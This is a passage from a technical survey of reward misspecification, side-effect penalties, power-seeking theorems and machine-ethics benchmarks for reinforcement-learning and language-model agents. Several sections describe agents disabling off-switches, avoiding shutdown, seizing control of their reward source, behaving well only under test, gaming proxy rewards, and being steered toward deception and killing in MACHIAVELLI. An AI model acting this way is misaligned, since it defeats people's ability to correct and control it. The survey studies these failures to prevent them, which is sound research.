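The approach assumes that the proxy's error is small wherever uncertainty is small, but many exploits violate this assumption. In Boat Race, an agent that has crossed the same arrow a thousand times can predict the tile's reward exactly, and annotators who score single moves may all agree that crossing an arrow is good. Neither the agent's uncertainty nor disagreement among annotators would then reveal that the loop is worthless. Like other penalties for uncertainty, the discount can also discourage an agent from trying a useful new strategy.

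A designer also has to be careful about what the discount covers. Doubt about a benefit is a reason for caution, but applying the same discount to a harm makes the agent more reckless. Suppose the penalty is 100 per injury, which gives the fast route an expected return of 0 and the slow route 4. If the designer halves the penalty's weight because the injury data are doubtful, the fast route's expected return rises to 5 and the vehicle takes it.

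## Harms the designer did not list

A delivery vehicle that stays within its limit on injuries may still drive across a flower bed, because a cost function or a rule covers only the harms written into it. Unintended damage of this kind is called a side effect. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) limits the term to damage that would remain even if the agent followed the best possible policy for its reward, which excludes accidents caused by poor learning. The paper divides the ideal reward into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat everything else. The task part is fairly easy to write, but the other part would have to cover everything that could go wrong.

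A delivery vehicle that crushes flowers on its way to the right door achieves its goal, but its reward leaves out the flowers. This differs from hacking the reward by leaving parcels at the wrong door. The formal definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues covers both cases, since crushing flowers to save time raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. A designer who notices the flowers can add a penalty for crushing them. For damage that nobody thought of, researchers have tried penalising disruption in general and inferring people's unstated limits from their behaviour.

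### Measuring impact on a small grid

An impact measure subtracts a penalty from the task reward at every step:

r(s,a) − β d(s′,b)

Here s′ is the state after the action, b is a baseline state representing how things would otherwise have been, d measures how much s′ and b differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot moves on a grid with two rows of three cells. It starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands in the cell between them. The robot earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 per move. Driving through the vase takes two moves and scores 0.8, while the detour along the bottom row takes four and scores 0.6, so with no penalty for breaking the vase, the robot drives through it.

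The simplest measure asks whether the robot can still get back to the baseline state. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. An agent whose task requires one irreversible act, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, then has no reason to avoid others. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead average the loss over all states:

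d(s′,b) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max{R(b,s) − R(s′,s), 0}

In the simplest version, R(x,y) is 1 if the robot can get from x to y and 0 otherwise. The grid has 11 states, five with the vase whole and six with it broken, because the robot can't enter the vase's cell until the vase is broken. The robot can reach all 11 at the start but only six after it breaks the vase, so the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour makes no state unreachable. If the penalty applies once, the robot takes the detour whenever 0.45β exceeds 0.2, so β must be above 0.44.

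Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed, measures changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies several auxiliary rewards. For each one, Qᵢ(s,a) is the return the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

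λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅)

Suppose one auxiliary reward on the grid is 1 after each step that leaves the vase unbroken, and another is 1 after each step that ends in the cell below the start. With γ = 0.9, the values for the first move are as follows.

| First move | Value for "vase whole" | Value for "cell below the start" | Penalty when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 9 | 0 |
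| Step down | 10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Step right, breaking the vase | 0 | 8.1 | 0.57 |

Stepping down incurs a small penalty even though it helps with the second goal, because the measure counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues used random numbers as auxiliary rewards instead of choosing rewards involving vases, on the theory that serious damage interferes with almost any goal. In one test, five random rewards were enough to stop the side effect.

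Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the thought that a broken vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. When the current task ends, the agent receives a bonus for the tasks it could still do:

β Σᵢ F(i) E[γ^Nᵢ]

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Nᵢ is the number of steps that task would take. If every state is equally likely to be the goal and γ is close to 1, the bonus on the grid is about β when the vase is whole and 6β/11 when it is broken, the same difference as before. All these methods compute extra values to judge what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward usually cannot express this kind of requirement.

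### Compared with what?

The baseline determines which changes count as the agent's doing. The obvious choice, the starting state, also counts changes that would happen without the agent. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. Once the diner eats the sushi, the change is irreversible, so an agent with an incentive to keep the starting state reachable takes the sushi off the belt. They call this interference. Under the definition in their 2020 paper, an auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more than the baseline policy does.

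A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose a vase is on the belt, moving towards the end, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting.

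Turner and colleagues' baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. However, an agent that drops a vase from a tall building would escape the penalty for breaking it, because once the vase is falling, it will break even if the agent does nothing. The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen later if the agent stopped acting after each choice.

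Comparing each action with doing nothing from that point on can still fail to prevent harm. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once outside, it has no reason to close the door, since the vase would now break if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, and rewarding every state in which the task is complete so that the agent won't undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent with a continuing reward has a reason to resist being switched off. In their view, the agent should undo effects that were only a means to the task, such as the open door, but keep effects that were its purpose, such as saving a vase it was asked to rescue. To do this, the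 agent has to distinguish between the two kinds of effect.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a driverless car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so an impact measure with inaction as its baseline would excuse a great deal of damage. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues reply in effect that it should be what happens by default, because bad outcomes the agent did not cause are not its side effects. This resembles Nozick's distinction between killing and failing to prevent killings. A care-home robot that rolls past a fallen resident would incur no impact penalty, though most people would blame it. Impact measures can therefore supplement a duty to help but can't replace it.

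### From toy grids to language models

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure on grids like those above. With the starting state as baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi. Comparing each action with doing nothing worked for both measures on the sushi, vase and box grids. Simply testing whether the agent could return failed on the box grid with every baseline, because the agent has to move a box there and every push is irreversible, though only one leaves the box stuck in a corner.

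Turner and colleagues added a test with an off-switch. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so it let the agent disable the switch, because staying on increases what the agent can do compared with being off. Their measure also penalises gains, and the agent using it left the switch alone. That agent passed all five of their tests, but only when it had a perfect model of the environment and could look several steps ahead.

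The 2020 experiments with future tasks counted unwanted effects per episode. In the last two puzzles, the agent had to collect coins without trapping boxes against walls.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
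| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The version with a baseline gives the agent credit for a future task only to the extent that an imagined idle agent could also complete it. The exact method needs too much memory for the largest puzzle, and with the neural network that replaces it, the agent still traps about one box per episode.

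*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported the largest early test. It used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which coloured cells live, die and spread. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing some cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that did not affect its reward. With a single auxiliary reward, which a network produced without any information about the task, the agent caused 39 per cent of the side effects of an unpenalised agent on one task and earned 111 per cent of its reward. Results on the other three tasks were mixed. Side effects fell to 28 per cent of the unpenalised agent's level on one, to 63 per cent on another, where the agent also earned less reward, and to about three-quarters on the last. The main comparison used the same game levels for training and testing, and side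 effects tended to rise as the number of levels grew.

The weight of the penalty was hard to set in all this work. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when the weight was too high. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers the weight step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. In a chaotic environment, where any movement eventually changes the weather, an accurate model would show every action having a large impact. A measure that ignores what people value treats all change alike. In Lindner and colleagues' example, a penalty on the mass of a chemical plant's waste may favor a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

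More recent work adapts these ideas, but the difficulty remains. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) penalises an action only for the losses in value that the agent imagines it would cause. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers and adjust the penalty's weight according to how often harm occurs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) relates side effects to language models that operate software. None of its trained models learned to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous.

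Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models on the box puzzle without giving them instructions about boxes. The models' hidden scores were 6.4 to 9.5 points below their observed scores, out of a maximum of about 45. The original puzzle deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. If the text version keeps those deductions, even the model with the smallest gap caused a side effect in at least 64 per cent of episodes, though the paper does not treat the gap as large.

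### Inferring limits that nobody stated

An impact measure needs little information about people, which is why it can't distinguish oxygen from poison. Another approach treats what people write or do as evidence of what they want. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced, the agent treats the written reward as evidence of the designer's aim in the environments the designer had in mind. If r̃ is the written reward and r* the true one, the agent assumes

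P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in training when the agent optimises r̃)

A designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in training. Bayes' rule uses this to give a probability for each possible true reward. Suppose a designer tests a delivery vehicle in a town without ice and gives ice a reward of 0. Values of 5, 0 and −50 would all have produced the same behaviour there, so the 0 is not evidence of ice's true value. A cautious agent that meets ice can plan for −50 and drive around it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares two forms of caution: planning for the worst of 100 sampled rewards, and subtracting a multiple of their variance.

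The method assumes that the designer's reward works well in training. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method therefore doesn't help if the reward already ignores a vase in the training room. The cautious agent also avoids new things that would be beneficial.

Inverse constrained learning infers forbidden actions from demonstrations. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed a version in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They assume that people know the reward and choose courses of action with higher rewards more often, but never choose a forbidden one. The algorithm looks for high-reward options that people unexpectedly avoid. In the three-route example, suppose drivers choose each route with a probability proportional to exp(reward/2). Without a ban, they would take the fast route 84 per cent of the time. The chance that ten drivers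 would all avoid it is about one in 100 million, so the algorithm infers a ban. Shehryar Malik and colleagues extended the approach to continuous problems in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a neural network to represent the constraint.

Inferring constraints from demonstrations works only if people share the stated goal, pursue it fairly well and respect their own limits. If drivers avoided the fast route because of a toll, the algorithm would wrongly infer that the route is forbidden. If some drivers speed, a strict version of the algorithm can't infer a speed limit. Demonstrations also don't reveal limits that nobody had a reason to break. For example, drivers who gain nothing by crossing a flower bed provide no evidence that it is off limits.

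The state of the world before the agent arrives is a third source of evidence. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) reason that if a room contains intact vases, people must have taken care not to break them. This reasoning assumes that people arranged the room as they wanted it. Krakovna and colleagues expect an agent that relies on this evidence to interfere when the world changes, as in the sushi example, because it compares everything with the starting state.

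### Do far-sighted agents seek power?

The off-switch test is an example of a wider concern. An agent that can still act has more ways to achieve almost any goal, so a far-sighted agent may have a reason to stay switched on and gain control, whatever its reward. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible rewards R, of the best return the agent could obtain from there:

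POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Attainable utility preservation is designed to hold roughly the same quantity steady. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, presents the method as a way to ensure people can still correct a faulty reward.

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, only the reward in the final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. The general theorem is that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among states as the second.

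The theorem applies when the environment is an MDP with finitely many states, its options have the required symmetry, and the agent follows an optimal policy. The results about final states also need a discount factor close to 1. The proof does not cover how an agent learns, and it counts possible rewards without giving the probability that a designer would write any of them. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown can choose one of the six rewards that favour it.

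Turner later argued against applying results about optimal agents to trained ones. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting agent need not aim at reward. David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that such theorems do not establish that artificial agents would disempower humanity. Keeping options open is a much weaker tendency than taking control from people. J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that random desires favour choices that leave more choices later, but that this gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

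Two later results partly answer the objection about training. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended the argument to non-optimal decision procedures that can be redirected towards many different outcomes by changing their settings. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), assume that training leaves an agent with some goal consistent with the rewards it received. Under further simplifying assumptions, they show that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The remaining dispute is whether real training produces agents with stable goals, and whether those goals vary as freely as the proofs require.

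### Should regulators forbid long-term planning agents?

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that if an agent pursues reward and can plan over long periods more effectively than people, its surest way to keep receiving reward may be to control whatever delivers it and stop people from interfering. Testing offers little reassurance, because a capable agent may recognise a safe test and behave well, while a test that gives it a real chance to take control is itself dangerous. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

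This argument concerns agents that pursue a reward signal, so the objection that designers don't pick rewards at random doesn't apply. But the argument depends even more on the premise that training produces an agent that wants reward, which Turner's essay disputes. Cohen and colleagues can answer that regulators should not wait for proof when a mistake might be irreversible.

Regulators may be unable to identify agents that plan far ahead, even if those agents are dangerous. An agent's discount factor is easy to check, but it may not show how far the agent plans, because an agent that sets itself subgoals can look hundreds of steps ahead in three decisions. A ban could also remove foresight that protects people, since a vehicle that plans only a few steps ahead ignores an injury 500 steps away. Supporters of a ban could reply that an overseer can provide this foresight, as in the MONA method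 of Farquhar and colleagues.

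## Benchmark experiments on ethical behaviour

Many of the researchers discussed so far tested their methods on problems they built themselves, such as the public civility game and the vegan version of Pac-Man. Such a test can show that a method works, but not whether another method would have done better on the same problem.

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* that this is typical of the field. Their search of seven databases returned 605 results, most of them irrelevant. It is unclear how many papers they kept, because they give 62 in the introduction and 48 in their account of the selection, and classify 50 different works in their tables. Very few research groups shared a test setting, and one team wrote all four papers on the civility game. In the only popular family of problems, groups of agents had to share resources fairly.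 Many other problems were grids with forbidden areas, where it was hard to distinguish ethics from ordinary safety.

Researchers also tended to compare their ethical agents with agents that had no ethical component, which is a low standard. In the three-route example, an agent rewarded only for deliveries injures 100 people per 1,000 trips. A vehicle that picked its route at random would injure 50, so it would count as an ethical improvement by this standard.

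### Ethical on average or in every episode

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares four training methods on the same problems. The study, still under review in August 2026, uses Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. It adds three rules, each meant to forbid something that earns points.

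| Dilemma | What counts as a violation | Agent trained without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No Killing | Killing a harmless creature, such as a cow | Killed in 95% of episodes |
| Sustainability | Each unit of wood taken beyond eight | Took about five units too many per episode |
| Proportional Force | Killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away | Did so about once in 71,000 steps |

The agent had almost no temptation to break the Proportional Force rule, so that dilemma could not separate the methods.

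The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty of 10 for each violation. Some versions also end the episode after the first or fourth violation. Another method adds up game reward and violations with a linear weighting, and the researchers tried five weights. The Lagrangian method limits the average number of violations per episode to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The last method follows the ESR criterion, which applies a utility function to each episode before averaging. Its utility for an episode with game score R and v violations is

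u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) R − cv

Here k is the number of violations the designer tolerates, c is a small penalty for each one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is close to 1 when x is well above zero and close to 0 when x is well below it. With k = 1 and c = 1, an episode that scores 34 is worth 34 without a violation, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two. A killing adds about 2.5 to the score, so the first still raises the episode's value, but the second cancels nearly all of the score.

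The agent's reward at each step is the change in u since the previous step. These changes add up to u for the whole episode only if rewards are not discounted. Singh and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 and estimate that this shifted returns by up to 3 or 4 points. The agent also observes its running totals, because the best action depends on how much of the tolerance it has used.

The study consisted of 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds per setting. The researchers then tested each setting for about 2,400 episodes, counting violations but not penalising them. The methods looked alike on average return and average violations. The unconstrained agent scored 37.1, and agents that almost never broke the No Killing rule scored between 30.9 and 31.9, whichever method had trained them. But an agent that kills once in each of ten episodes has the same average number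 of violations as one that kills ten times in one episode and never in the other nine.

The table compares three agents with similar returns on No Killing.

| Training method | Average return | Killings per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, one killing tolerated | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
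| Linear weighting, lowest weight | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to the weighted agent because it earned the highest return. However, killing raises the return in this game, and the weighted agent killed nearly twice as often as the other two, which explains some of its bad episodes. A weighted agent with a return of only 32.9 averaged 1.18 killings in its worst tenth of episodes, much closer to the ESR agent's 1.04. The ESR agent earned a higher return than this weighted agent and still killed less in its worst episodes, so it has an advantage, but a smaller one than the table suggests.

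The Lagrangian agent is a fairer comparison, since it matched the ESR agent on both averages. It killed more than once in about 31 of 2,400 episodes, compared with about 10 for the ESR agent. Its training limited the average number of killings but set no limit for a single episode.

The ESR agent's objective, rather than its extra information, seems to have caused the difference. When the researchers showed a weighted agent the same running totals, it still behaved like the other weighted agents.

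ESR's advantage matters only if the designer tolerates some violations. Otherwise, a fixed penalty that let the episode continue worked about as well. The agent trained with this penalty killed in about 1 per cent of episodes and scored 31.8, while the strict ESR agent killed in almost none and scored 30.9.

On Sustainability, the ESR agent committed more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes, compared with 55 per cent for a Lagrangian agent with a similar return. This evidence is weaker because one seed collapsed. The researchers also report that the ESR agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes. If every seed had committed more than one violation in a tenth of its episodes, that average would have been at least 2, so the seeds must have behaved very differently from one another. The paper's tables also seem inconsistent about how often the ESR agent killed at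 all on No Killing. The figure is 48 per cent of episodes in one table and 56 per cent in another.

Singh and colleagues also tried learning the utility function from pairs of episodes, which a program labelled according to their own rule. On Proportional Force, no episode in the training data contained more than one violation. The learned function then ranked some episodes with three violations above episodes with one, and the agent lost about 1.5 points of return without becoming any safer. The training episodes showed mostly good conduct, so they gave the learner no information about how much worse repeated violations are.

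All these results come from one game. The study also leaves out Sauté RL, the method by Sootla and colleagues that tracks how much of a harm budget remains, so it doesn't show whether the ESR agent improves on an existing way of limiting harm in every episode.

### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

Craftax tests one rule at a time, whereas *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small environments in which norms conflict. Most are variations on the trolley problem. A robot on a grid must reach a goal while trolleys run towards people, animals or other robots. The robot can pull levers to divert a trolley or push someone onto the track to stop it. The task reward is 100 for reaching the goal and −100 if the robot comes to harm, with a small penalty for each step.

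The benchmark scores an agent against a ranked list of norms. Each norm gets a value M between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the weight of each higher norm is

(sum of all lower weights + 1)/β

where β is the smallest difference in compliance that matters. With two norms and β = 0.01, the upper norm has a weight of (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200, and the score is

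(200M₁ + M₂)/201

An improvement of 0.01 on the upper norm therefore counts for twice as much as perfect compliance with the lower one.

In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people unless the robot diverts it towards three others or pushes a bystander into its path. The table shows the formula applied to each choice, first with a ban on personally causing harm as the upper norm, then with minimising deaths as the upper norm.

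| Choice | Deaths | Score with "no personal harm" first | Score with "fewest deaths" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When the ban has top priority, a robot that does nothing scores almost as well as one that diverts the trolley, although its inaction leads to two more deaths. The two robots are ranked correctly, but the extra deaths barely change the average score. With six norms, the top weight is about 21 billion times the lowest, so the lower-priority norms have practically no effect on the score.

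Rosen and colleagues tested an agent that acts at random and four trained agents. Three of the trained agents use PPO, a standard learning algorithm. One receives only the task reward, another also receives a fixed penalty for moral cost, and the third uses a Lagrange multiplier. The fourth trained agent uses constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm by Achiam and colleagues. The table shows results for four of the 14 combinations of scenario and norm ranking they report.

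| Scenario | Top-ranked aim | Random | Task reward only | Lagrangian | CPO | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or divert | No personal harm | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| Push, divert or sacrifice itself | No personal harm | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |
| Standard trolley switch | Fewest people harmed | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| The "Switch7" layout | Fewest people harmed | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |

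The agent with the fixed penalty, which the researchers call reward shaping, scored highest in all 14 rows. The Lagrangian agent scored below the random agent in 13 rows and below the agent with no moral training in six. Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe reinforcement learning methods often fail when norms conflict.

The random agent scores 0.955 despite having no moral aims. It probably seldom manages to push anyone under a trolley, and that alone earns nearly all the points when the ban on personal harm comes first. The random agent does much worse when the top norm requires action, as in the standard trolley problem. The score therefore measures whether behaviour fits the ranking of norms, which an agent can achieve through incompetence. It does not measure whether the agent reached its goal, so it needs to appear alongside the task return.

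The success of the fixed penalty is not very surprising, because the agent trained on almost exactly what the test measured. The training cost adds up the weights of the norms an agent breaks, while the score adds up the weights of those it keeps. The extended version of *MoralityGym* (2026) gives a penalty weight of 50 on a normalised cost, so breaking the top norm lost the agent about 50 points, half the reward for reaching the goal. If the robot could reach its goal only by pushing someone, it would still gain by pushing.

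The Lagrangian agent may have failed more because of its settings than because of the method. Its multiplier started at 0.001, and a run of a million steps contained only about 61 rounds of updates. Rosen and colleagues used mostly default settings and took the Lagrangian and CPO agents from a different software library than the other PPO agents. In Craftax, where training lasted a thousand times longer, the Lagrangian agent matched the ESR agent on average return and violations.

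Another weakness is that, for a norm against an action such as pushing, the cost counts only the first breach in each episode. Once the robot has pushed one person to their death, it incurs no further cost under that norm for pushing another. A separate norm may count the total number harmed, but in the two-norm example it carries only 1/200 of the weight. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking also cannot represent a dilemma in which two norms have equal force.

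### Text adventures with moral labels

Earlier benchmarks used text adventures, whose stories offer more varied moral situations than a grid. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika et al., 2021) introduced Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark of 25 games from the 1980s with the morally relevant events marked in more than 400,000 lines of source code. The work took a team of students six months. Each label records whether an event is good or bad, whom it affects and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3.

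"What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?" (Hendrycks et al., 2021) found that the rewards in text-based adventure games often encouraged bad behaviour. In expert solutions to the games, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral. The researchers gave agents an "artificial conscience", a language model that judges whether a proposed action is immoral and, if so, makes the agent less likely to choose it. The paper reports that this reduced immoral behaviour without reducing progress in the games.

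The benchmark measures immorality by adding up the seriousness of an agent's bad actions. Murder counts as 3 and attempted theft as 1, so three attempted thefts add as much to the score as one murder. The designers meant the scale only to rank actions by seriousness, and a ranking doesn't justify adding the numbers.

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, made up of 134 games in which the player chooses from a list of actions after each passage of a story. The newsletter Import AI (2023) reports that it has 572,322 scenarios and 2,861,610 annotations, or five per scenario. Pan and colleagues used language models to produce the annotations, which cover behaviour such as deception, harm to others and seeking power.

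Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of these games to test a method that steers an agent after training. A classifier estimates which actions involve a particular kind of wrong, such as killing. The agent then chooses from a mixture of its original policy and one that favours the actions the classifier considers acceptable:

π(a) = (1 − α)P_agent(a) + αP_classifier(a)

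With α = 0 the classifier has no effect on the agent's choice of action, and with α = 1 it alone determines that choice. The table gives points as a percentage of the maximum, and the other scores are scaled so that a random agent scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
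| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Language model told to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |
| Steered by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 89 |

Training for points alone increased violations by 62 per cent over random play. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their steering method produces more ethical behaviour than the artificial conscience, which Pan and colleagues had already used in training. The difference is small and came with a larger loss of game score. The artificial conscience reduced violations by 56 points and game score by 2, while steering with α = 0.5 reduced violations by 62 points and game score by 14. With α = 1, the agent scored no better than random play. The language model, LLaMA 2 from 2023, also scored close to random, so its low number of violations may reflect poor play as much as restraint.

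Steering works better against a single type of violation than against violations overall. An agent steered away from killing with α = 1 killed half as often as the random agent. The scores for all violations are averages over agents that each avoided one type, and avoiding one type can encourage another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents that killed less tended to deceive more, probably because lying is often an alternative to violence in the stories.

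This method lets the designer change the agent's priorities without retraining it, but someone else can also reverse them. Mujtaba and colleagues took agents trained with an artificial conscience and steered them towards wrongdoing. Deception and killing then rose close to the levels of the agent trained only for points.

### Language models trained on moral rewards

Agents in these games learn from points, whereas a language model already has some grasp of moral ideas from its training text. It may still behave badly when doing so is rewarded. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put language models into repeated games with a moral setting, and none behaved morally throughout when incentives conflicted with morality. GPT-4o-mini had the highest morality score, while Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest. The models behaved worse when their opponent behaved badly. They also behaved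 worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other.

Tennant and colleagues (2025) made moral judgement part of the training reward. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes their method, which trains a language model with PPO on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The reward is

R = R_game + αR_action

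where R_game is the payoff from the game and R_action is a moral judgement of the move. Like the fixed penalty per injury, the moral term works only while it outweighs what the model gains by betrayal.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* uses a second language model to judge the model's reasoning instead of its move. The judge scores the reasoning from 0 to 4, considering its quality, its consistency with duty-based ethics, whether it supports the chosen action and whether the model seems to be gaming the test. This could reward good reasons instead of behaviour that happens to be right. However, the judge's scores had not been checked against human moral judgements, so they are a proxy reward, and a model might raise its score by learning to write convincing justifications.

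Training on one game also leaves open how a model will behave in other situations. *MoralReason* (2025) trains a model to follow a moral framework in one set of scenarios, then gives it new ones with only a generic instruction to be helpful. This tests whether the model still applies the framework without a reminder, though both sets consist of written dilemmas. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), earlier studies found that language models often give different verdicts on the same dilemma when asked again, and that small changes in wording make this worse. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of how a model will usually judge a dilemma.

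### From games to conduct elsewhere

A game allows controlled comparisons that would be impossible on a street. Singh and colleagues could change the training objective while keeping the network and the game the same, and let agents kill thousands of simulated cows to see what difference the change made. The results are good evidence of how an objective affects behaviour in that game, but none of these experiments directly tested whether the same agent would behave well elsewhere.

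One obstacle to using these methods outside games is the lack of an exact record of events. In Craftax, a program counts killings by comparing the state before and after each step. A delivery vehicle may not detect that it has forced a cyclist off the road. Even with a perfect record, what counts as a violation depends on the designer's definition. Under the Proportional Force rule, an agent that kills a distant archer who is shooting at it counts as having struck first. Hendrycks and colleagues strongly discourage using their moral labels in deployed systems, partly because moral norms differ between cultures and change over time.

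Most of these benchmarks also test little of how agents act under uncertainty. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that each choice in a MACHIAVELLI scenario always leads to the same next scene. The trolleys in MoralityGym follow fixed tracks. In both, an agent can therefore learn what each action will cause, and never has to decide whether a 5 per cent chance of injuring someone is acceptable. Craftax involves chance, but its rules count only violations that occur, so they don't penalise a reckless act that happens to cause no harm.

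An act in a story also means something different from the same act in real life. A language model that stabs a rival in an adventure game harms nobody and may be doing what the genre calls for, so this is weak evidence that it would help a user hurt someone. A model that plays a kind hero may still deceive a customer when its instructions reward sales. Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge that games do not capture the complexity or consequences of real decisions, and recommend testing their method in fields where mistakes matter more.

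The number of test episodes also limits what a benchmark can show about serious but rare harm. Even if an agent completed 2,400 episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as 1 in 800, or about 1,250 injuries in a million deliveries.

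## Driving, medicine and public policy

Researchers cannot let an untrained agent practise on traffic, patients or a national epidemic, so they train and test agents on simulations or on records of what people did. Most results therefore depend on a model that the researchers built themselves.

### Sharing risk on the road

A self-driving car distributes risk whenever it decides how much room to give a cyclist. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, make that decision explicit. Their planner doesn't learn a policy. At each moment it generates many possible paths, scores them and follows the best one for a single step. For every path and road user, it calculates

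risk = chance of a collision × harm

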